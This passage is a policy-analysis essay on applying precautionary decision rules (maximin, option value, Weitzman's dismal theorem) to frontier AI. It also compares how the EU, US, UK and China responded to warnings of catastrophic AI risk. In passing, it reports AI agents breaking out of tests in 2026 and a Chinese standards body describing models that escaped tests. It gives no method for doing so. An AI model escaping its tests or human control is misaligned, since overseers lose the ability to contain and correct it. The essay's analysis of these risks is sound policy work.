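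Hansson thinks maximin captures what precaution means, which is avoiding the worst. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. An expensive AI rule may fail to prevent a catastrophe. If the worst case is bearing the rule's expense and suffering the catastrophe anyway, an official who follows maximin should reject the rule.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because nobody can give precise probabilities. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence about AI could remove the ambiguity, but someone who wants to avoid risk would still favour strict rules even if they knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 1%.

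### When caution forbids everything

Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that a strong precautionary principle gives officials no guidance. He accepts the weak version, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Since regulation creates possible risks of its own, the strong version forbids every option, including inaction.

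His examples include a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water, in which an official who had to avoid every possible danger could have chosen neither the old limit nor a stricter one. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would have caused more than 100 deaths a year. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Spending that much could kill about 30 people a year, on the most pessimistic estimate of the deaths that lost income causes. Higher water bills might also lead households to use private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

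Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precaution because they look at one danger at a time. They notice losses more than forgone gains, and they fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones. They can call either withholding or releasing an AI model precautionary, depending on whether they picture an engineered pandemic or a patient the model might have helped to cure.

The objection is strong against the principle he describes but weaker against European practice. In its guidance, the Commission already asks officials to compare the costs of acting and not acting, and the courts reject purely hypothetical risks.

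Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has studied the dangers that protective measures create. In 1995 he and John Graham, who later ran OIRA, edited *Risk vs. Risk*, a book of case studies on the subject. They classified these dangers by whether they are of the same type as the original danger and whether they affect the same people.

An AI rule may replace one risk with another or move the same risk elsewhere. If a government restricts a well-guarded commercial model, criminals may turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, leaving the public in the same danger. If the rule delays a medical tool, patients avoid the tool's errors but remain exposed to those of tired doctors. A strict rule in one country might also move risky development abroad, shifting the local risk to people who live near the laboratories there, although the consequences of a loss of control would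 cross borders.

Wiener wants governments to look for measures that reduce several risks together. Vaccines and better ventilation, for example, would help against both natural pandemics and ones engineered with AI. Such measures are easier to defend than a ban, but they would do little about a loss of control over AI. Where no such measure is available, Wiener wants governments to choose how much precaution to take by weighing the risks it reduces against those it creates. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly treats precaution as a "continuous variable" and stresses the trade-offs of prioritizing some risks.

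Wiener's approach has a weakness in practice, because a company that opposes a rule can nearly always suggest a danger that the rule might create. Officials should hold the claim that a rival will take the lead to the same standard of evidence as the claim that a model will escape.

### Narrower principles for catastrophe

Sunstein himself has defended a principle for catastrophic harm. Officials following it would pay close attention to the worst cases even when they cannot estimate how likely those are, but would also consider the costs of prevention and the new risks it creates.

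Sunstein is much more sceptical of maximin as a general rule. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2019) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most circumstances, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports prevention, because the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that expected value favours preventing it. Maximin adds something only in the other two, where extreme losses are unusually probable or where nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even there, he sees a difficulty if prevention is very expensive or eliminates very large gains.

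Sunstein has since written about AI itself, and doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that it will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Break-even analysis still works if analysts can at least put limits on the harms and gains. It fails if the harms could range from nothing to human extinction and the gains from nothing to trillions of dollars. He also warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

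He recommends comparing payoffs even when probabilities are missing. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring a country $2 billion a year at best and lose it $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the country would choose the ban, but if it can easily bear a $10 million loss, it should probably take the chance. Maximin is more attractive when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not itself cause very large losses. When waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, and accepts that some will prove excessive.

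This position is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part to judgement. The possible gains from releasing a frontier model are rarely similar to those from delaying it, and people who disagree about the catastrophe usually disagree about the size of those gains too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had proposed a stricter test in 2006, based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Under this test, officials should follow maximin if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what caution guarantees, and would find the worst result of the other options unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic. In Gardiner's illustration, one choice leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds has good reason to pick the second.

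A month of testing for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon could meet these conditions, provided the tests work. An indefinite halt to all frontier AI would not, because many people care a great deal about the medical and economic benefits they would lose. A halt in one country also would not guarantee the safer outcome if developers elsewhere continued.

The condition that a threat be realistic matters more for AI than for a familiar poison. According to Hopster, scholars who otherwise disagree about the precautionary principle seem to accept this condition. Some loss of control is realistic because it has already happened on a small scale, when agents broke out of tests in 2026. Those incidents do not settle whether a permanent loss is realistic, and officials who expect one will differ from those who don't over which threats count as realistic.

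In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel criticises Gardiner for choosing cases that are too easy. If a cheap measure is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, nearly every decision rule favours it, so the case shows little about what to do when the measure is expensive or may fail. Steel wants a principle that also works in these harder cases. He first requires officials to avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them. They then specify how much evidence they need, how serious the harm must be and what precaution follows. The precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which for Steel means consistent and efficient.

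A precaution is consistent if the reasoning for it does not also count against it. Suppose officials restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible path to catastrophe, and they propose delaying frontier models by a year because the models could plausibly lead to engineered pandemics. If the delay has an equally plausible path to catastrophe, perhaps because a careless rival takes the lead, the same principle counts against the delay. Officials would then have to find a different precaution or set a higher standard of evidence that only one of the two dangers meets. Among consistent precautions, the most efficient is the one with the smallest drawbacks.

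Steel's test answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis better than a fixed minimum of evidence does, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects can also exceed that minimum. The test is less helpful when delay would cause a great many ordinary losses but no catastrophe. Those losses would not make the delay inconsistent, however large they were, and the efficiency criterion only compares one precaution with another. A government that applied Steel's principle to AI would still need to decide how much loss from delay it would accept.

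### Losses without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman approached the same problem from within cost-benefit analysis. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) set out what became known as the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, even if it is very unlikely to happen.

An analyst with only a short record of past losses can estimate how widely losses vary, but the true variation could be greater. The analyst therefore has to average over every amount of variation that fits the record. This makes extreme outcomes more likely than if the variation were known, and produces a "fat tail", in which probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially as losses grow.

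Weitzman combines this with a standard assumption about poverty. An extra meal is worth more to a person who has almost nothing than to a rich one, and in many economic models its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. To find out how much people today should give up to protect a little future consumption, the analyst calculates:

E[C^(−η)]

C is future consumption as a share of today's, η is a positive number that measures aversion to risk, and E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. As C falls towards zero, C^(−η) rises without limit. If consumption growth has a fat tail of very bad outcomes, C^(−η) rises faster than the probabilities fall, so the average is infinite.

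A simpler example in dollars has the same structure. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 1 in 100 chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it five times less likely. The $1 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion loss adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion loss adds $40 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase made the loss twenty times less likely, the additions would be $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total would never pass $20 billion.

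With the fat tail, the expected loss depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. It is $150 billion with a cutoff of $1 quadrillion and $310 billion with a cutoff of $10 quadrillion. Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a value on the survival of civilisation, a larger-scale version of the value of a statistical life. The whole analysis then depends on that value, which can matter more than the discount rate. His climate estimates, which he called extremely crude, were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

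William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important. But *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later paper, he explained that the infinite loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. He also objected that the assumption about poverty would commit society to paying an unlimited amount to remove even a minute risk of extinction, such as that from an asteroid. No society does this, and none could do it for more than one risk.

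Weitzman replied that the particular mathematics was somewhat arbitrary and that other versions had roughly similar implications. Weitzman (2011) again put more weight on the basic ideas than on the formal theorem. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. They could not reject the theorem in a meta-analysis.

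For AI, Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity. If an analyst counts only people alive now and gives each life a finite value, human extinction is an enormous but finite loss, and a small enough reduction in its probability does not justify a large sacrifice. Counting all future generations could in practice make the loss unlimited. But if delay could also lead to extinction, delaying and proceeding would both have an unlimited expected loss, and the analyst could not say which was larger.

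Weitzman's warning about unlikely but extreme outcomes still applies. The most extreme AI scenarios may account for most of the expected harm, so an analyst who tests a policy only against the median expert's forecast may miss most of the harm the policy is meant to prevent.

### What delay can cost

Extremely good outcomes may also be possible. Rowell's *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* points out that scholars have written a great deal about managing worst cases but hardly anything about best cases, such as a cure for cancer or an end to mosquito-borne diseases. Sunstein calls these possibilities "miracles" and sees them as a reason to be cautious about regulating new technology.

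Delay can also cause irreversible losses. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI would lead to treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths, an assumed figure, postponing the treatments by a month would result in about 50,000 more deaths. To save more lives than that among people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. The deaths caused by delay would be permanent, but humanity could still correct the policy that caused them, which it could not do after extinction.

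A lost lead is harder to assess. If a rival is careless or hostile, falling behind could itself be dangerous, and this is the strongest reason to doubt a delay that only one country imposes. But the argument depends on what the rival does. In the table, the figure for waiting fell from −200 to −980 if a rival went ahead. If both countries agreed to test their models, and each could check that the other was complying, the figure would move back towards −200. The rival's developers may also have reason to go slowly, since they too could lose control of a model.

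### Which mistake officials can undo

Option value is the extra value of a choice that leaves room to change course. The lake town's council gained it by measuring the ice before ordering a cooling tower. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that option value can justify postponing an irreversible project, such as flooding a valley for a dam, even if the project's expected benefits exceed its costs.

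Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. It brings 100 points of benefit if it is safe and does 500 points of harm if it is dangerous and nobody can withdraw it. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40 points. A year of testing reduces the benefit of a safe model by 10 points because of the delay. If the tests always give the right answer, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81 points, because no dangerous model is released. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is still worth 56 points. Waiting is better as long as the tests catch more than 18% of dangerous models.

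Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it after it has done 20 points of harm. Releasing it immediately is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20, or 88 points, which is more than waiting is worth even with perfect tests. Early release is better as long as the harm before withdrawal stays below 90 points. The time between the first sign of trouble and an effective shutdown can therefore matter more than the probability of danger.

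This favours delaying publication of a model's weights if the model might help with biological weapons, since nobody can recall the copies. It favours releasing a customer service chatbot and correcting its mistakes. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* recommends rules for particular uses of AI and redress after harm occurs. That approach would work well for the chatbot, whose operator can refund a customer, but compensation cannot help people killed in a catastrophe.

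Option value can also favour waiting to regulate, and Circular A-4 recommends real options methods for that case. A licensing law might permanently drive research teams abroad or create a protected group of large companies that then lobbies to keep the law.

Governments have easily undone some of their AI measures. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. These reversals weaken the objection that any early rule will be permanent, although a rule that companies have spent years adapting to would be harder to remove. A rule with an expiry date keeps more options open than a permanent one, provided that officials do not renew it automatically.

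Sometimes both proceeding and delaying risk irreversible harm. The hidden fault that Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to catch could pass into every later model, but a country that imposes the wait alone may never catch up. Keeping the wait to 60 to 90 days would limit what a cautious country could lose, but it would also limit how much anyone could learn before the next step. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly tests improve and how close the rival is, so it cannot be determined from option value.

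## Whether regulatory tradition explains the different receptions

Each government has official guidance on choices of this kind, and the guidance differs. In response to warnings about AI, the EU passed a binding law, the United States relied mostly on voluntary testing, the United Kingdom set up a research institute, and China issued registration rules and safety guidance. Regulatory tradition, meaning the established method of appraisal and the habits of the officials who use it, may explain these different responses.

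If regulatory tradition explains the different responses to claims of catastrophic AI risk, the four jurisdictions should differ in much the same way across many risks and over many years. Each should also respond consistently while its method of appraising risk and the evidence stay the same. Officials who accept or reject a warning should at least sometimes cite their appraisal rules as the reason.

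### How Europe and America changed places

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described a reversal between the United States and Europe that a fixed tradition could not explain. In a 2012 summary of his book *The Politics of Precaution* for The Regulatory Review, he wrote that American health, safety and environmental standards were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990. The United States led on pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and the approval of new drugs. After about 1990 the EU became stricter, with bans on beef hormones and on antibiotics in animal feed, restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops, and a comprehensive chemicals law. The ban that Pfizer challenged dates from this later period.

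Vogel attributes the change partly to voters, because public alarm about particular risks became louder and more frequent in Europe, and partly to politicians. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he calls the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 the last major American environmental law. In 1995 the Republicans took control of Congress and turned against regulation, while the EU gained three "green" members, Sweden, Finland and Austria. His third cause is the rules for assessing risks. American procedures increasingly aimed to avoid regulating something harmless, while European procedures increasingly aimed to avoid missing something dangerous.

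Even in this account, the rules resulted partly from politics. Americans tightened their criteria after analysts complained that earlier regulations were too strict, and Europeans turned to precaution after a series of failures that many people blamed on lax regulation.

### A random sample of risks

Vogel chose prominent cases, and other cases might have produced a different history. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues therefore compared European and American rules on a random sample of risks in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They collected 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic studies, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules. They scored the year +1 if Europe did, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the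 rules were equally strict or they could not tell.

The average score was close to zero, and the individual risks followed very different patterns.

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

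Only five risks went from being regulated more strictly in the United States to being regulated more strictly in Europe, and one went the other way. The researchers gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of, and found that the average score moved towards Europe by 0.06 points between the first five years and the last five, as much as if three risks in a hundred had changed sides.

The study has weaknesses too. For 12 of the 33 ties, the researchers had found no information on regulation and scored a tie by default. They compared written rules, not enforcement, and gave every risk the same weight, however many people it killed.

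Vogel replied that his argument was about important risks caused by business. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) answered that at least 80 of the 100 risks come directly or indirectly from business, and that only 6% of those fit his pattern. Since 1990, the United States has regulated tobacco and fine particles, two of the deadliest risks in either book, more strictly than Europe. It also took more precautions than Europe against BSE, the disease behind the European court ruling of 1998, in its rules on British beef and blood donors.

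Wiener and colleagues also dispute Vogel's point about appraisal. White House review of costs and benefits began under Carter and Reagan, about a decade before the supposed turning point, while the EU began adopting impact assessment only in 2001. If such reviews restrain regulation, they should have done so in the United States before 1990 and in Europe after 2001, which is nearly the opposite of what Vogel describes.

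Frontier AI is prominent and comes from business, so it is more like one of Vogel's cases than a risk picked at random, and the sample cannot show which side will be stricter about it. The comparison also leaves out China and includes Britain only as part of Europe. But Vogel and his critics agree that no fixed culture of risk explains the record. Wiener and colleagues instead emphasise particular crises, the public's reaction to them, and the people and institutions that deal with each risk. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already considered the merits of each case, political systems, perceptions of risk, protectionism and legal systems, and found that none fully explained the pattern.

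### Which experts a government believes

A tradition might influence how officials reason without making them consistently strict or lenient. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, has made the best case for this. Jasanoff (2013) recalls in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* that rich countries with the same science reached different conclusions about the same chemical, although many people in the 1970s had expected them to agree. She calls what differs "civic epistemology", which *Civic Epistemologies* defines as the culturally specific ways in which the public expects a state to produce, test and use knowledge.

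*Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) compares what makes an expert credible in the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans look for sound science, free of influence from money or politics, so the usual way to discredit an expert is to allege such influence. The British rely more on the expert's good judgement and record of public service. Germans rely on committees whose members represent every relevant point of view. Jasanoff treats the BSE disaster as an example of how the British approach can fail when a narrow group of well-meaning experts misjudges a problem too complex for them.

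Parts of the AI record fit this description. When Anthropic warned of danger, David Sacks accused it of regulatory capture. Britain hosts the secretariat of a report chaired by one eminent scientist. In China, which Jasanoff did not study, the warnings reached officials through professors and a former diplomat, all with long public careers, which looks more British than American. But such matches are easy to find in hindsight. The same American culture also produced a bipartisan outline for licensing AI in 2023, four months after the head of OpenAI asked for a licensing agency.

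*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) found that "robust and coherent political cultures" lay behind policy on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops. At the time, women in the United States, Britain and Germany all had fairly liberal access to abortion in the first three to six months of pregnancy. Legally, abortion was a constitutional liberty in the United States, a decision for two doctors in Britain, and a crime with exceptions in Germany. On this issue, culture affected the legal reasoning much more than the practical result. The reasoning could still matter later, since the American right to abortion depended on the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, which changed in 2022.

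### Tradition in studies of AI policy

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for differences of this kind in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China. They measured how strongly other words are associated with "safety", on a scale where 0 means that the words appear together no more often than chance and 1 means that they always appear together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38) and "stability" in China (0.24). They conclude that "safety" refers to a product fit for certification in the EU, a system that works reliably in the United States, and a service that does not disturb public order in China.

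The study is good evidence of how official documents are worded, but weaker evidence of how governments weigh catastrophic risk. The certification procedures that feature prominently in the European texts apply to high-risk uses of AI, not to frontier models. The American texts include Biden's order, so part of the logic Guo and Zhang attribute to the United States lasted less than 15 months. They acknowledge that officials may not act as their documents suggest.

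Scholars who explain AI policy by tradition also disagree about what the tradition is. Many describe European AI law as an expression of fundamental rights, but Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that the EU uses the language of rights to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) attributes policy differences to shared stories about a people's identity and the role of government in technology. Each account is plausible, but a long history includes both caution and boldness, so almost any policy can be explained by it. For example, the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* treats the Trump administration's opposition to a new federal AI regulator in March 2026 as typical of a long American reluctance to intervene. But three months later, the same administration sent the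 letter that led Anthropic to shut off two models.

Public attitudes don't explain the policies well either. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, although their governments had taken very different approaches. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The proposals concerned work, policing and war, not catastrophe, and survey answers put less pressure on politicians than an angry campaign does. The result is still evidence against the idea that the United States regulates AI less because its public is less worried.

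European specialists are not all receptive to the warnings, either. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, several respondents were more concerned about near- and mid-term harms to society than about existential risk.

### The four records side by side

The American record needs two rows because the response changed so much between presidents.

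| Government | Form of response | Risk accepted | Stated reason | Formal appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding duties for the most capable models; voluntary code | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Health, safety, rights and the internal market | Published in 2021 for uses of AI; none for the model rules |
| US, 2023–24 | Pledges, presidential order, proposed reporting rule | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Security and defence supply | Burden estimated for the reporting rule; benefits not quantified |
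| US, 2025–26 | Voluntary testing, export-control letter, pledges | Mainly cyberattacks; later, models that break into systems | Innovation and national security | None published |
| UK | Research institute and voluntary testing; promised law postponed | Catastrophic harm in 2023; more emphasis on security since 2025 | Understand the technology before legislating | No bill to assess by the end of 2025 |
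| China | Registration of public chatbots; guidance on frontier risks | Political content in binding rules; weapons and loss of control in guidance | Development and security together | Public consultation; no published cost-benefit analysis |

The differences between the four governments have changed over time. In November 2023 all four signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Biden had just ordered developers to report on their models, and von der Leyen had quoted the warning that AI could cause extinction. Fifteen months later Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. No government's regulatory tradition changed enough in those months to explain the shift.

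The American reversal is the clearest evidence against regulatory tradition as the explanation. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, while the 2003 version of Circular A-4 was still in force. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, agencies were using the 2023 version, which made regulation easier to justify. If the Circular had determined the response, the order should have been signed under the 2023 version and revoked under the 2003 one. Trump restored the 2003 version in February 2025, and it stayed in force while his administration moved from Vance's speech to the government testing and export controls of June 2026.

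The other governments also changed course while their established guidance or doctrine stayed the same. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and then postponed them, both before the Treasury issued its new Green Book in February 2026. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for frontier models, and the European Parliament added them in 2023, although the Communication of 2000 had not changed. Within a year, Chinese standard-setters moved loss of control from the end of a list of ethical risks to their governing principles, under a doctrine that Xi had stated in 2014.

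Regulatory tradition could still explain a change in policy that followed new evidence, because a stable method should produce different decisions when the evidence changes. This is plausible for Brussels, where ChatGPT came out between the two decisions, and for Washington in 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. It doesn't explain the change in January 2025, when nothing new about the danger of AI emerged between Biden's last day in office and Trump's first.

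Officials also rarely cite their appraisal rules. Vance and Sacks spoke of lost innovation and captured regulators without offering a cost-benefit analysis. Sunak's case for learning before legislating resembles the Green Book's advice on uncertainty, but he presented it as common sense. The precautionary principle appears in the EU's voluntary Code but not in the articles of the AI Act. Chinese officials fit the prediction best, because they constantly repeat the phrase about development and security, but that phrase can support almost any decision.

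The strongest objection to the tradition explanation is that governments mostly did not carry out the appraisal, and their own procedures did not require a full one for most of these measures. A method that officials did not apply could have influenced their decisions only indirectly. For example, they may have chosen a pledge because they knew a rule would have to pass a review.

### The rival explanations

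Industrial interests seem to explain how heavy a burden governments impose better than whether they take a warning seriously. There is some evidence that governments go easy on the developers their economies depend on. The EU's model rules fall mostly on American companies, and France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken them partly to help European ones. Starmer wanted American investment and delayed his bill. But the United States and China both have large AI industries and, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, organise regulatory authority differently. American developers had much the same interests in December 2024 as in February 2025. They also disagree with each other. OpenAI welcomed a national framework, while smaller companies complained that they could not read it. An article in ProMarket allows for national interests prevailing over business in some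 places and companies capturing the regulator in others.

Rivalry with China gives Washington a reason not to slow its own developers. The EU may face less of this pressure. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) argues that AI is more valuable to the EU and its partners as an input to the economy and society than as a geopolitical end in itself. But Biden also competed with China by restricting its access to advanced chips, and he still wanted reports from American developers. A government competing with a rival can oppose reporting because it takes up developers' time, or demand it to find out what developers have built. Rivalry does help explain why American officials present AI dangers as security threats and keep their tests secret.

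The change of president best explains what happened in January 2025, and it fits Vogel's account of American regulation becoming a partisan issue. Changes of leadership explain less in the other cases. Britain's change of government in 2024 led to a new promise but no law. China's safety guidance changed while Xi remained in power. The Trump administration went from dismissing AI safety to testing frontier models in about 16 months.

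Legal powers explain much about the form of each response. Biden used a law on military supplies and Trump used one on exports, because neither required a new vote in Congress. The CAC could add AI to its existing supervision of online services. British ministers had no power to make developers hand over their models, so they asked for voluntary access. These powers affect how quickly officials can respond, but they don't explain when officials decide to act. For example, the export law that Commerce used in 2026 had existed since 2018.

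Bengio has delivered much the same warning in or to all four places, so his testimony comes close to a test of whether experts' access matters. The responses still differed, so being heard is not enough to determine the response. Policy can also shape access, since leaders tend to invite advisers whose advice they already want.

Incidents and new products fit the timing of government action better than any of these explanations. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, the CAC had drafted and issued rules for generative AI, Britain had announced its taskforce, the European Parliament had voted for duties on the underlying models, and the White House had obtained its first pledges from companies. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the Commission threatened recalls, American companies made new pledges, and China's standards committee described models that had escaped from tests. This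 agrees with what Wiener and colleagues found for older risks. The Chinese example is weaker, because the committee publishes a new framework every September anyway. Trump's cancellation of Biden's order was also not prompted by any incident.

### What tradition does shape

The responses to the breach also show that tradition affects the legal form a government chooses. Faced with much the same event, the Commission relied on a statute, the US government accepted promises, and the Chinese government covered the danger in technical guidance.

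The wording also differed. The American pledges use the language of computer security, while European officials look for "systemic risk" and Chinese officials ask whether people remain in control. These terms affect which evidence counts. For example, an American tester can record a break-in but has no official category for a gradual loss of human control.

Responsibility for producing the evidence varies in a similar way. It falls mainly on developers in the EU and China, on a public institute in the United Kingdom, and, in the United States, on any agency that wants to issue a binding rule.

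Some AI rules do not fit these regulatory traditions. Jasanoff describes American biotechnology regulators as assessing only the products, while Europeans treated genetic modification itself as a risk. For frontier AI, both the EU and Biden's Commerce Department chose a threshold based on how a model is made, using the amount of computation in its training. The American states have also departed from the federal pattern, which *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes as piecemeal and voluntary. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. State legislatures do not have to follow Circular A-4, so their laws are stronger evidence against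 a single American culture of risk than against the Circular's influence.

Legal form may matter most for how long a response lasts. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order with a signature, whereas the Commission needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council to repeal the European model rules. A response written into statute can therefore continue after a government's leaders have lost interest in the warning that prompted it. But regulatory tradition did not force Biden to use an order. Congress had the power to pass a law, but the parties could not agree on one.

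### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal appraisal files would show whether an analysis ever changed a decision. British files might show that ministers dropped a draft bill because officials could not demonstrate value for money, or that they dropped it before anyone had estimated its costs and benefits. American emails might show that officials chose a voluntary framework to avoid OIRA review. In that case, the regulatory tradition would have shaped the response because officials were trying to avoid its requirements. Chinese files would be the most informative, since outsiders know least about how the leadership weighs development against security, but they are the least likely to become public.

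Researchers could also run an experiment in which they give officials in the four capitals the same description of an AI danger, with a numerical probability added to half the copies. If appraisal habits matter, the number should change more recommendations in Washington than in Brussels. The researchers would need to compare officials of similar rank and political views, and they might struggle to recruit any in Beijing. Officials might also be more willing to follow the manual in an experiment than when a minister is waiting for an answer.

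Comparing similar rules from different US administrations would provide a test closer to real decisions. If the new Congress passes a law on frontier models, an agency may have to write the detailed rules under Circular A-4, and a later president could revise them without changing the Circular. If both versions imposed similar duties, the Circular's method would look more important than it does now.

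Hammitt and colleagues' approach could also work for AI. Researchers could take the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts and score the four governments' rules on each one for every year since 2023. If tradition dominates, the order of the governments from strictest to most lenient should stay much the same across risks and years. If incidents matter more, we would expect governments to tighten rules first on whichever risk has just caused harm.
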